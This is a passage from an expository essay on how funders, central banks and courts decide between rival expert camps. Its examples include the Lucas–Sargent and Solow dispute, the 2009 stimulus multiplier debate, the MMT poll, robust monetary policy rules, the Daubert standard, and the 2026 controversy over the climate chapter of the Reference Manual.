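The table of costs for the GM grass shows how much such research could be worth, if the dispute turns on a fact. At equal weights the licence has an expected cost of 25. If a perfect test showed which camp was right, the minister could follow that camp, at an expected cost of 7.5, so the test would be worth up to 17.5. A less reliable test is worth much less:

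| Chance that the test is right | Action if it favours A | Action if it favours B | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ban | Unrestricted sale | 17.5 |
| 80% | Ban | Licence | 4 |
| 60% | Licence | Licence | 0 |

If a test is right 60 percent of the time, the minister would choose the licence whatever it showed, though the test may still interest scientists. A good hedge therefore makes weak tests less valuable, so the funder should save its money for a decisive one. This calculation could have helped the funders of the obesity trials, because a trial is unlikely to be decisive unless both sides have agreed how to judge it.

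Tests of this kind will not settle a conflict of values, and Coefficient Giving accepts this about its own worldviews. So it makes sense for funders to pay for tests where the camps disagree about facts and to split the budget where they disagree about values. Backing a single camp suits funders who are too small to do either, or who have good reason to be confident in that camp.

### Groups that declare their own question

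If a funder gives every camp an equal share, people have a reason to start new camps. Suppose five camps each get 20 percent of the budget. If one splits in two over a minor point of definition, each of the six camps gets about 17 percent, so the two halves together get 33 percent without having produced a new idea. A group whose work fails by every existing standard can also claim a share by saying it was asking a different question.

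Dividing money by credibility, as Coefficient Giving does, solves the first problem if the two halves share the credibility of the original camp. It does not solve the second, because the funder has to decide how credible a new question is before anyone has worked on it. Entry conditions can help, provided that a camp can meet them without its rivals' approval of the question:

- The camp states its question precisely, along with what the question presupposes and what would count as a wrong answer.
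- It names a decision that the answer could change, and explains why the existing camps' work cannot answer the question.
- It describes its rivals' best case well enough for the rivals to accept the description.
- People from outside the camp check its data and arithmetic, which they can do without accepting its question.
- It says in advance which results would lead it to give up or ask for less, and by when.
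- If it has split off from a funded camp, its first grant comes out of that camp's share.

A camp that meets these conditions should get a small grant for a fixed time, and larger ones only if it does what it said it would. Astrologers could probably meet most of the conditions once, by saying precisely what a birth chart predicts and which results would count against them. Any larger grant would then depend on the results.

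The conditions suit factual questions better than moral ones. A camp that thinks insects matter morally cannot name an experiment that would prove it wrong, though it can say which findings about insect nervous systems would make it less concerned. Strict conditions also favour established fields, which have had time to make their questions precise. Someone who asked in 1800 why matter attracts matter could not have said what a wrong answer would look like, and most physicists had stopped asking. A funder could set aside a few percent of its budget for questions like that, expecting most of the money to achieve nothing.

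## Macroeconomics: rival schools and policies tested in several models

A foundation can divide its money between camps, but a country has one budget and one official interest rate. Economists have argued for decades about how to set them, and often about which models should count as evidence. In the late 1970s, leading members of two schools dismissed each other's questions, each with a respectable reason.

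### Why Lucas and Sargent rejected the old models

In the 1960s American officials came to rely on large forecasting models built on the ideas of John Maynard Keynes, who had argued that governments could fight slumps by spending more. Each model was a set of equations, fitted to past data, for variables such as consumption, investment and wages. Lucas and Sargent (1979) called such models "of no value in guiding policy" in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*.

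Lucas and Sargent accepted that the Keynesian models made decent short-term forecasts. A forecast of what will happen if the government carries on as before only needs past patterns to continue. Predicting the effect of a new policy also requires knowing which patterns would survive the change, and they thought the models gave no reliable way to tell. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after a paper Lucas published in 1976.

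Suppose, for example, that unemployment, in percent, always equals 6 minus the difference between actual and expected inflation. When prices rise faster than people expected, each firm mistakes part of the rise for extra demand for its own product and hires more workers. Inflation has fluctuated around 2 percent for years, so people expect 2 percent. An economist studying those years will find that unemployment equals 8 minus inflation. The government concludes that 4 percent inflation will bring 4 percent unemployment, so it raises inflation to 4 percent.

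| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment according to the fitted equation | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year under the old policy | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| First year of the new policy | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Later years | 4% | 4% | 4% | 6% |

The equation works until people get used to the new policy. After that, inflation is twice what it was before and unemployment is the same.

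American models of the late 1960s predicted that 4 percent inflation would go with 4 percent unemployment, and many economists urged the government to accept the inflation. In the 1970s inflation passed 10 percent and unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s. Lucas and Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale". Oil prices also soared in those years, so the decade was a less clear test of the models than that phrase suggests.

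More data would not necessarily have settled the dispute. Sargent had shown that as long as policy follows a steady pattern, the same statistics can fit both the Keynesian view that predictable changes in the money supply affect output and the rival view that only unexpected changes do. Lucas and Sargent found that their new models fitted past data about as well as the Keynesian ones, and took this as evidence that a good fit is no reason to rely on a model for policy advice.

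They also wanted economists to return to two "classical postulates", that people act in their own interests and that markets clear, meaning prices adjust until supply equals demand. Keynes had given up the second because mass unemployment seemed to contradict it. Uneasy Money's *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* (2022) separates the call to restore these postulates from the statistical criticism, and observes that Lucas and Sargent were harshest about their abandonment. The distinction helps an outsider, who can accept that expectations change with policy and still doubt that the labour market cleared in 1933.

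### Why Solow would not discuss the details

Robert Solow of MIT, a leading Keynesian, told Arjo Klamer in an interview in the early 1980s why he did not debate Lucas and Sargent on their own terms. He said that talking to them "doesn't work very well", partly because the two sides started so far apart (quoted in Econlib, 2009).

Economic Sociology's *Robert Solow's sarcastic economics* (2018) reprints the comparison that made an interview with Solow famous. If a stranger sat down and announced that he was Napoleon, Solow would not want to discuss cavalry tactics at Austerlitz with him, because that would tacitly accept the claim. Solow said that Lucas and Sargent liked nothing better than technical discussions, which drew attention away from their basic assumptions. He found those assumptions ludicrous and responded "by laughing".

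Solow had a point. Anyone who argues about how quickly firms recognize that a price rise is general, in a model where markets always clear, has already granted that markets clear. Refusing to accept that presupposition can be reasonable, but an outsider cannot tell from Solow's laughter whether it is. Solow would have helped a minister more by naming a fact that the new models could not explain.

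The economist Paul Romer criticises both sides in *Solow's Choice*. He agrees with Lucas and Sargent that something was fatally wrong with the big models, and academic work on those models collapsed. But he faults them for offering policy advice from their own approach before other researchers had begun to vet it, and Solow for choosing sarcasm over serious engagement. In *Reactions to Solow's Choice*, Romer later credited Solow with building models to explain why wages do not fall in a slump.

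Later economists combined the two schools. Cochrane (2014), in *Lucas and Sargent Revisited*, writes that New Keynesian models kept most of Lucas and Sargent's method, including the assumption that people plan ahead and use information well, but added prices that adjust slowly. Noahpinion's *Thus passes Robert Lucas* judges that macroeconomics remains largely Lucasian, although most macroeconomists object to at least one of Lucas's basic ideas. A minister who adopted either school's whole programme in 1980 would have accepted much that economists later dropped.

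### The 2009 dispute over fiscal stimulus

In February 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s, the US Congress passed a package of tax cuts and spending worth about $787 billion. Economists had two bitter arguments about it at the same time.

One was about the multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each extra dollar the government spends. If the multiplier is 1.6, $100 billion of public spending raises output by $160 billion. If it is 0.4, output rises by only $40 billion, because private spending falls by $60 billion. Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, advisers to the incoming president, used a figure of about 1.6. John Cogan, Tobias Cwik, John Taylor and Volker Wieland simulated the package in a New Keynesian model and found effects on output and jobs only about a sixth as large.

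Much of that gap came from assumptions that both sides could write down, such as how long the central bank would keep interest rates near zero. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo showed that a New Keynesian model can produce a multiplier well above 1 if rates are stuck near zero. Because this was an estimate dispute, a minister could have asked each side for its multiplier under the same interest-rate assumption and treated the remaining difference as ordinary uncertainty.

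The other argument was about which models should count as evidence. Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago argued that the government has to get the money it spends from somewhere, so a stimulus only displaces other uses of that money. John Cochrane, then also at Chicago, said that graduate programmes had stopped teaching the ideas behind the stimulus decades earlier. Paul Krugman replied that economists were living through a "Dark Age" and had forgotten what Keynes taught them. An official who averaged the two sides' multipliers would have settled this argument without realising it, because giving a model half the weight counts it as evidence.

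Events did not settle either argument, because nobody could observe what unemployment would have been without the stimulus. Romer and Bernstein had forecast that unemployment would peak at about 8 percent with a stimulus and 9 percent without one. It reached 10 percent in October 2009. Critics concluded that the stimulus had failed, while defenders concluded that the recession was deeper than anyone had known in January. If unemployment would otherwise have reached 11 percent, the stimulus lowered it by about as much as Romer and Bernstein had predicted, even though their forecast of the peak was badly wrong.

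Collins (2013), in *Consensus in economics and biology*, notes that a panel of leading economists largely agreed about the stimulus's effect on jobs, and suggests that a question about its costs and benefits would have produced more dispute. The panel had already voted on both questions in February 2012. About 80 percent agreed that the stimulus had lowered unemployment by the end of 2010, but only 46 percent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs.

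### How far leading economists agree

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business runs that panel. Its members come in equal numbers from seven top economics departments, and they say how strongly they agree or disagree with short statements about policy. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed their votes on the first 80 statements. Only 6 percent of answers contradicted the majority view, and about a quarter were "uncertain" or something similar. On 32 of the statements, nobody contradicted the majority.

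Gordon and Dahl defined agreement generously. Forty-one percent of the panel were uncertain whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would add at least 1 percent to growth in 2012, and 54 percent disagreed that they would. Gordon and Dahl counted that as consensus because nobody agreed with the claim. When they instead counted every answer that differed from the most common one as dissent, the share of dissenting answers rose from 6 to 30 percent.

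They also looked for camps among the panellists and found none. Economists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, were no more likely to vote alike. On statements that separated free-market answers from those concerned with inequality or market failure, no group consistently gave one kind or the other. Panellists disagreed most on subjects with little published research. Subjects with a large academic literature had 8 percentage points fewer dissenting answers and 25 points fewer uncertain ones than subjects with none.

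*Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) reports that two later teams re-analysed the panel's votes and found that they did vary with political leanings. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that Gordon and Dahl treated 41 selected economists as representative of the profession. In a broader survey of economics professors, just under half opposed raising the minimum wage, and Democratic and Republican voters gave quite different answers on many questions.

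The finding is probably sound for the people it covers. It means that economists at the top American departments, who share training and standards of evidence, mostly answer the same questions in the same way. But they would also do so if they all belonged to one camp. To learn whether there are other camps, an outsider has to ask people the panel leaves out, and let them say whether the statements are worth voting on.

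### How a poll can manufacture consensus

In March 2019 the panel voted on modern monetary theory (MMT), a school that had become prominent because some politicians on the American left used it to argue for large public programmes. The Kent Clark Center's *Modern Monetary Theory* reports the votes on two statements about countries that borrow in their own currency, both shown to panellists under that heading. The first was that these countries "should not worry about government deficits" because they can always create money to cover what they owe. The second was that they "can finance as much real government spending as they want by creating money".

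| | Deficits are no worry | Unlimited real spending |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0 | 0 |
| No opinion | 1 | 3 |
| Disagreed | 15 | 11 |
| Strongly disagreed | 22 | 24 |
| Did not answer | 4 | 4 |

The theory's supporters said the statements were not theirs. Wray (2019), in *A Conspiracy Against MMT?*, wrote that no economist would agree with the statements and that MMT holds the opposite. According to MMT, a government with its own currency cannot run out of money, but it can run out of workers and materials to buy, and spending beyond that point causes inflation. Bill Mitchell, another supporter, said the statements did not resemble the theory's core claims.

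Supporters of the theory could be expected to complain about the poll, so the most telling criticism comes from a mainstream economist. David Andolfatto, then a vice president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, wrote in *The Chicago Booth Survey on MMT* (2019) that he thought most supporters would have answered exactly as the panel did. His fairer version of the first statement was that a country with a floating exchange rate and debt in its own currency need not worry about technically defaulting, and he added that nobody disagrees with this. The blog Croaking Cassandra often uses the panel's results, but its post *Modern monetary theory, old-school fiscal practice* (2019) describes this poll as not one of the panel's best.

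Several panellists' answers counted as votes against MMT, even though an MMT economist could have given the same reasons. Oliver Hart of Harvard warned of inflation once the economy is close to full capacity, which is also part of the theory. Richard Thaler of Chicago disliked the second statement and guessed that it was true in some sense, but thought inflation would appear at some point.

Coverage of the poll then left out much of the detail. Chicago Booth reported that the poll found no unabashed fans of the theory. CRFB's *Economists Agree*, from a group that campaigns for lower deficits, described "universal agreement" among 42 top economists, although four had not answered. The Blaze's *Top economists are polled on economic policy espoused by AOC* told its conservative readers that none of the 42 supported the theory's basic tenets.

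A vote is evidence about a dispute only if the two camps would vote differently. If both would reject a statement, unanimous rejection doesn't show which camp is right, or even which camp the voters belong to. Anyone can get such a result by asking people about an extreme version of a rival's view. Wray suspects the poll was part of a campaign against the politicians who had taken up the theory, but careless wording would explain it just as well.

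A bad poll doesn't make the theory right, and many of the panellists might also have rejected a fair statement of it. The real disagreement is partly about how close an economy can get to full capacity before prices rise quickly, and a poll could have asked about that. For example, it could have asked how likely inflation would be to exceed 5 percent within two years if a government raised spending by 2 percent of national income, without raising taxes, when unemployment was 4 percent. Both camps could answer, and their answers would probably differ. A pollster can catch most bad statements of a camp's views beforehand by asking a few of its members whether they agree with them.

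### The same words under different names

The heading on the poll may have influenced the panel. Javdani and Chang tested how much economists respond to the name attached to a claim. Between October 2017 and April 2018, 2,425 economists in 19 countries rated 15 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Everyone saw the same statements, most by prominent mainstream economists. A computer randomly attributed each to either a mainstream source or someone further from the mainstream, such as a Marxist economist. A separate group saw no names.

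The average rating was 3.6 when a statement carried a mainstream name. A less mainstream name lowered it by 0.26 points, about as much as if one economist in four had answered one step lower. The drop was roughly a fifth of the standard deviation of the answers and appeared in 12 of the 15 statements. Removing the name lowered the average by 0.41 points. Yet 82 percent of the participants said that people should reject a claim only on the basis of its substance.

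Javdani and Chang conclude that ideology and authority both bias economists. But an economist who is unsure about a difficult claim may reasonably take a respected author's support as evidence for it. Javdani and Chang reply that a real difference in credibility would affect everyone alike, whereas the drop in agreement grew from about 5 percent of a standard deviation among economists on the far left to 36 percent on the far right. That is evidence of political bias, but it doesn't rule out a reasonable judgment about credibility. An economist who thinks Marxists are wrong about many connected questions has some reason to expect them to be wrong about the next one, as in Ann and Beth's disagreement about abortion.

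Statements under a less mainstream name did better than statements under no name, which simple hostility to outsiders doesn't easily explain. However, the people who saw no names had been told that this was to make them judge the content alone, which may have made them more critical. Only about 15 percent of the economists invited took part, and the researchers chose complex statements on which bias was likely to show. Even so, the participants fell short of the standard most of them endorsed. A minister who wants economists' opinion of a proposal could send it to half of them under its author's name and to the other half under no name, and see how far the answers differ.

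### Testing one policy in several models

Central banks cannot wait for the schools to agree, because they have to set an interest rate every few weeks. One solution is to test a rule for setting the rate in each school's model. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1999, revised 2001) did this with five models of the US economy, which differ in how quickly inflation and output respond to interest rates.

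They measured the damage from a rule by adding how much inflation varies to how much output varies around the economy's capacity, with output weighted by how much the central bank cares about it. They tuned each rule to do as well as possible in one model, then ran it in the others. The table shows how much more damage each rule does than a good simple rule designed for the model it is running in, when output counts a third as much as inflation.

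| Model the rule was tuned to | Rule responds to inflation and output | Rule responds to inflation but not output |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrer and Moore's | 5–27% | Unstable in all three other models |
| The Federal Reserve Board's | 2–6% | 20–121% |
| Orphanides and Wieland's | 0–27% | 11% and 83%, and unstable in the third |
| Taylor's | 17–22% | 48–204% |

"Unstable" here means the model has no single outcome. People can come to expect higher inflation for no particular reason, and the rule allows that expectation to come true. The rules that ignored output failed this way most often when they relied on forecasts of the distant future. The economy in Fuhrer and Moore's model changes slowly, so the best such rule there used forecasts four and a half years ahead. It did only about 2 percent more damage in that model than the comparison rule, so a central bank that used no other model would have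 had no warning. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, an earlier study by the same three economists, found a similar problem with complicated rules, which fit one model closely and typically do badly in the rest.

Levin and colleagues then looked for a rule that would do well in all five models, and arrived at this one:

new rate = last quarter's rate + 0.4 × (forecast inflation − target) + 0.4 × (output gap)

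The forecast is for a year ahead, and the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's capacity. If the bank targets 2 percent inflation, expects 3 percent and sees output 1 percent above capacity, it raises the rate by 0.8 percentage points. With output weighted at a third, this rule did at most 16 percent more damage than the comparison rule in any of the five models. When output counted as much as inflation, the maximum was 20 percent.

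The method resembles robust decision making, since the aim is a policy that does tolerably well whichever model is right. Levin and colleagues gave the five models equal weight in their search for the rule, but the weights hardly matter if the rule is nearly the best available in each. An economist who trusts only Taylor's model and one who trusts only the Federal Reserve's can both accept the rule.

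They could not always find such a rule. For a central bank that cared only about inflation, the best compromise did 139 percent more damage than the comparison rule in one model. The choice of goal therefore affects whether a good compromise exists, and economists cannot make that choice for a government.

Wieland and other colleagues later built the Macroeconomic Model Data Base, which has grown to well over a hundred models. It puts them in a common format, with the same definitions of inflation, output and the interest rate, so that a user can run a chosen rule in many models and compare the results. This has made it much quicker to check a proposal against rival models, which used to be a research project.

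### Schools that are missing from the set

Testing a policy in several models leaves out any school whose models are not included. All five models in the study by Levin and colleagues assume that people use information about the future as well as they can, that prices adjust slowly, and that money has no effect on output in the long run. This excludes Lucas and Sargent's original theory, in which prices adjust at once, and the theories of post-Keynesian economists, who reject the assumption about how people form expectations. Because the five models share these assumptions, they provide fewer than five independent tests, as is also true of five experts who trained together.

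The choice of policies to test can also exclude a school. The study compared only rules for setting interest rates. Supporters of modern monetary theory would rely more on taxes and public spending to control inflation, so finding even a perfect interest-rate rule would leave their proposal untested.

Some schools are missing because they have not written their ideas as equations that a database's software can solve. Andolfatto has heard colleagues complain that MMT's supporters will not produce a model. He replies that policymakers argue in English and that mainstream economists could help to write the equations. One of his readers objected that mathematics forces people to state their assumptions and check that they are consistent. That is true, but an argument can be correct before anyone has put it into equations.

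If none of a central bank's models represents a particular school, the bank could pay an economist from that school and one of its own modellers to build one together, then test its preferred policy rule in it. This would cost very little compared with a policy mistake. If the school's economists think equations would distort their view, the bank can still ask them when they would expect the rule to fail, and check whether any of its models has been run under those conditions.

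## Judges and juries facing rival experts

A juror has to give one verdict, on a question the law has already fixed, after hearing the experts the parties chose to bring. A plaintiff who loses usually cannot sue again, even if a better study appears five years later, whereas a central bank can ask for another model and change its interest rate again next month.

Unlike ministers and funders, jurors have a legal rule for doubtful cases. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. In most American civil cases the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not true, so a juror who puts the chance at exactly 50 percent should find for the defendant. In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

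### Can it cause the disease, and did it here?

Someone who sues over a harmful drug or chemical generally has to prove both general causation, that the substance can cause the disease, and specific causation, that it caused the plaintiff's own disease. Many scientists spend their careers on the first question and think their methods cannot answer the second.

Courts often use arithmetic to get from disease rates in a group to the chance that an exposure caused one person's disease. Suppose 16 in every 100,000 people who work with a certain solvent get a kidney disease each year, compared with 10 in every 100,000 other people. Six of the 16 cases are extra, so the chance that the solvent caused any one worker's disease seems to be 6/16, or 37.5 percent. If R is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among others, the chance is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only when R is above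 2.

| Cases per 100,000 workers (10 among others) | R | Chance that the solvent caused a worker's case | Result if there is no other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 37.5% | Every worker loses |
| 20 | 2.0 | 50% | Every worker loses |
| 25 | 2.5 | 60% | Every worker wins |

In the first row, six workers whom the solvent harmed get nothing. In the last, ten who would have fallen ill anyway get paid.

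Some epidemiologists, notably Sander Greenland and James Robins, reject the arithmetic itself because it counts only extra cases. If the solvent gives a man at 50 a disease he would otherwise have had at 60, it has harmed him, but it may add little to the number of cases in a study. The true share of workers harmed could therefore be well above 37.5 percent. Facts about the individual, such as a high dose or a family history of kidney disease, can also raise or lower the figure.

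Two experts may seem to contradict each other when they don't. One might testify that a solvent raises the rate of a disease by 60 percent, and the other that she examined the plaintiff and found no other likely cause. Both could be right, and a juror would still have to decide whether the solvent caused the plaintiff's disease.

### Who counts as the field

Before a jury hears an expert, a judge may have to decide whether to allow the testimony. The oldest American rule comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The court required a technique to have "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and looked for it among physiologists and psychologists. It might have found wide acceptance if it had looked among professional lie detector examiners instead. Some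 states, including New York and Illinois, still use versions of the *Frye* rule.

In a framing dispute, the choice of field can decide the case. Suppose an organic farmer sues a seed company because modified genes have spread to his maize, and an ecologist wants to testify using a model of how pollen travels. If the field is ecology, the model may be generally accepted, but a field that narrow lets each camp certify its own methods. If the field is all of plant science, the geneticists can in effect veto a method they have never needed, because they are the larger camp.

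Federal courts replaced this rule after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents blamed the defects on Bendectin, a drug the children's mothers had taken for morning sickness. The maker's expert had reviewed studies of more than 130,000 patients and found none showing that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished reanalyses of the human data.

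Credentials were no basis for choosing between the two sides. Justice Blackmun (1993), writing for the Court, noted that the drug maker's expert had advised the National Center for Health Statistics on birth defects. One of the families' experts had a doctorate in statistics from Berkeley and ran a section of California's health department. The two sides mainly disagreed about what kind of evidence could show that a drug is harmful to people.

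The Court told judges to assess whether an expert's method is reliable. EBSCO's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* lists four factors: testing, peer review and publication, error rates and the standards that control the technique, and general acceptance. Each can be hard to apply when camps reject each other's standards. A camp's own journals may publish work that its rivals' journals would refuse. Nobody can calculate an error rate without agreement on the right answers, and to assess general acceptance, a judge must again choose which field counts. Testing is the most useful factor, provided both camps would accept the result.

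Peer review helped to decide the Bendectin case. *Peer Review and Publication* (Haack 2007) recounts that, after the case returned to the appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski pointed out in 1995 that none of the families' experts had published their Bendectin work in a scientific journal. The families lost again. Kozinski also held that they had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, the same threshold as in the table.

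The test that lawyers call "fit", from *Daubert*, is better suited to disputes over which question to ask. It concerns the link between the expert's question and the court's, so a judge can apply it without choosing between camps. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in that case that a method can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, an astronomer can use the phases of the moon to help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether a full moon made someone behave irrationally.

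Chief Justice Rehnquist (1993), in a separate opinion, worried that the ruling would turn judges into amateur scientists, and said he did not know what "falsifiability" meant. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges and reported in 2001 that only about 6 percent clearly understood falsifiability and 4 percent clearly understood error rates, although most understood general acceptance. Beecher-Monas argues that many judges avoid the science and rely on rules of convenience, and so exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit baseless evidence.

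Two later rulings completed the framework, as *Expert Testimony* in Issues in Science and Technology explains. In one of them, *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Supreme Court added that general acceptance does not show that testimony is reliable if the whole discipline is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example. Experts therefore can't qualify merely because others in their discipline agree with them, but a judge still has to decide which disciplines are unreliable.

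The current version of Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, dates from December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the rules committee's reporter, describes two changes. The side offering an expert must now show the judge that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements. Many judges had been letting jurors decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. The expert's opinion must also stay within what the method can support, because jurors may not be able to tell when it goes further than that.

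The second change should help when experts answer one question and then draw conclusions about another. A toxicologist who has shown that a solvent damages kidneys needs further grounds for saying that it damaged this plaintiff's. But the rule does not specify whose standard of reliability to use. A judge who agrees with GRADE's designers will assess the same cohort studies quite differently from one who agrees with its critics.

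### Brewer's objection to letting juries choose

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), the legal philosopher Scott Brewer imagines mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle the matter, twelve people who know no advanced mathematics hear both groups and decide. Brewer thinks American courts do something disturbingly close to this.

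Brewer argues that a person must understand the aims and methods of science to choose between competing scientific experts on good grounds, and that most judges and jurors lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. On this argument, a choice made that way is "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that the chooser has no adequate reason to think it picks out the truth. A verdict that depends on it is therefore often unjustified in law as well, because people are entitled to a decision that is not arbitrary, an entitlement Brewer calls intellectual due process.

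One reply is that even a weak clue helps. If the better-credentialed expert were right 60 percent of the time, a juror who followed credentials would do better than one who tossed a coin. Goldman's five sources of evidence suggest several such clues. But lawyers weaken them, because each side hires the most impressive witness it can afford. Both sides' experts may then look equally good, as in *Daubert*.

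Another reply is that a jury only has to decide whether one side has met its burden of proof, not find the scientific truth, so it can reasonably answer "no" when it cannot tell who is right. This seems correct, but it does not help a juror who finds for the plaintiff. That juror has to believe the plaintiff's expert, at least provisionally, so Brewer's objection applies in full.

Beecher-Monas accepts the ideal of intellectual due process but thinks judges can learn enough science to meet it. Brewer favours giving the decision to people who have both legal authority and scientific training. Either remedy would help with a botched statistical test, but less with a framing dispute, because a judge with more scientific training might already belong to one of the camps. For example, a judge trained in epidemiology might distrust animal experiments, while one trained in toxicology might not.

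### The breast implant panel

Federal judges can also appoint their own experts, though few do. In a survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, about a fifth of the judges who replied had done so. Those who had reported that the outcome was nearly always consistent with the appointed expert's advice, so the choice of expert is very important.

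The best-known example came from lawsuits over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women said the implants had given them diseases of the immune system. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who coordinated the federal cases, appointed a national panel of four scientists: an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reported in late 1998 that the research did not show that implants caused these diseases. Pointer had their testimony recorded so that courts around the country could use it.

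The dispute was partly about definitions. Most large studies had counted established diseases such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, but some of the women's experts said the implants caused a new, atypical illness that those studies could miss. A panel of epidemiologists alone might have left that claim out. Having four disciplines on the panel made it easier to consider both the established diseases and the atypical illness, and the panel did not find good evidence that implants caused either.

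Pointer also asked the panellists which of their conclusions other qualified people in their fields could reasonably dispute. This is a good question to ask any neutral expert, because it keeps one person's judgment from being mistaken for the view of a whole field.

The panel took more than two years. Lawyers for the women objected that one member had financial dealings with a manufacturer while serving, but Pointer let the report stand. The report covered only the diseases the panel was asked about, so a lawyer could not rightly cite it as proof that implants were safe. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, and later evidence strengthened that link.

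### Making the experts talk to each other

English courts demand more of the parties' own experts. An expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the paying client, and an expert's report must describe the range of opinion on a disputed matter. A judge can order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute, and why. The statement resembles the record a minister might keep of two camps' questions and answers, except that the experts write it themselves.

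Australian courts have questioned experts together, a practice lawyers call concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually write a joint statement first. They then sit side by side while the judge takes them through each disagreement, and they can question each other. England adopted a version in 2013 after a pilot in Manchester. Hazel Genn's interim evaluation was favourable, but it covered few cases and relied largely on participants' opinions.

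| Remedy | How it helps in a framing dispute | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed experts | They can say which questions the parties' experts left out | Choosing their disciplines may choose the camp |
| Joint statement | It shows whether the experts disagree about facts or about the question | They may agree on an answer to a question the law did not ask |
| Questioning together | An expert can immediately say "that is not what I measured" | A confident speaker may dominate |

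When experts dispute how to frame the question, the joint statement is probably the best value because it costs little and lets each expert state the exact question he or she answered. Concurrent evidence should make evasion harder, but most Australian and English civil trials have no jury, so they offer little evidence of how American jurors would respond to it.

### How jurors weigh rival experts

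Judges have long complained about hired experts. The US Supreme Court remarked in 1858 that opposing opinions "may be obtained in any amount", a line quoted in *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts. Saks (2023) cites an experiment that suggests why. Researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to think they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than the defence group did, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation. The gap may be larger in real cases, because lawyers can also choose experts who already agree with them.

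Saks also notes an old fear that lay people give experts too much weight. Experiments suggest that whether they do depends on how hard the testimony is to follow. In 1996 Joel Cooper and colleagues showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made a worker ill. They varied one expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When jurors could follow it, they judged mainly by what the expert said.

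The Supreme Court assumed in *Daubert* that an opposing expert would help jurors spot bad science. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested this in 2008 with a written trial transcript. They varied the quality of the defence expert's research and gave the prosecution either no expert, an ordinary opposing expert, or one who explained the flaws in the defence expert's methods. Hearing an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general and more likely to convict, but no better at telling sound research from flawed research.

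Other studies are more encouraging. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that they considered the content of the testimony as well as the witness. In another study, Hans and colleagues showed 480 people from a jury pool a mock trial involving DNA evidence. Most understood the evidence moderately well, though some made mistakes. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 study of 3,576 American criminal trials, judges would have reached the same verdict as the jury about 78 percent of the time, and they disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult.

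That agreement suggests that replacing juries with ordinary judges would not solve Brewer's problem, though it does not show that either was right, since judges and jurors can share a mistake. Of these mock trials, only Levett and Kovera's tested whether jurors could detect weak research, and none tested whether jurors notice when two experts are answering different questions. Testing this would be easy and more useful to courts than another study of credentials.

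### Who may describe a field to judges

American judges who want neutral background can read the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center publishes with the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 with a new chapter on climate science. Both publishers had stopped offering the chapter by mid-August.

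The attack began with a letter from 27 Republican attorneys general, led by John McCuskey (2026) of West Virginia. They said judges should resolve disputed science through ordinary litigation, not by reading what a committee had decided. They objected that the authors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, worked with a Columbia University centre that supported climate lawsuits. They also objected to the advice that judges applying *Daubert* consider whether the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had accepted an expert's methods or findings. ProPublica reports that West Virginia's solicitor general complained of an assumption that some evidence is "automatically more credible".

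The Center removed the chapter eight days later in a one-sentence letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Democratic AGs urge revival of judicial manual's climate chapter* that the Center later said it had acted because of Republican threats to its funding. In June, twenty-three Democratic attorneys general asked for the chapter to be restored.

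Clark's *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter* (2026) reports that in July President Trump told officials to examine the Academies' federal funding. The Academies kept the climate science chapter online until 7 August. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) says that an independent review will examine how the chapter came about, not "the validity of climate science".

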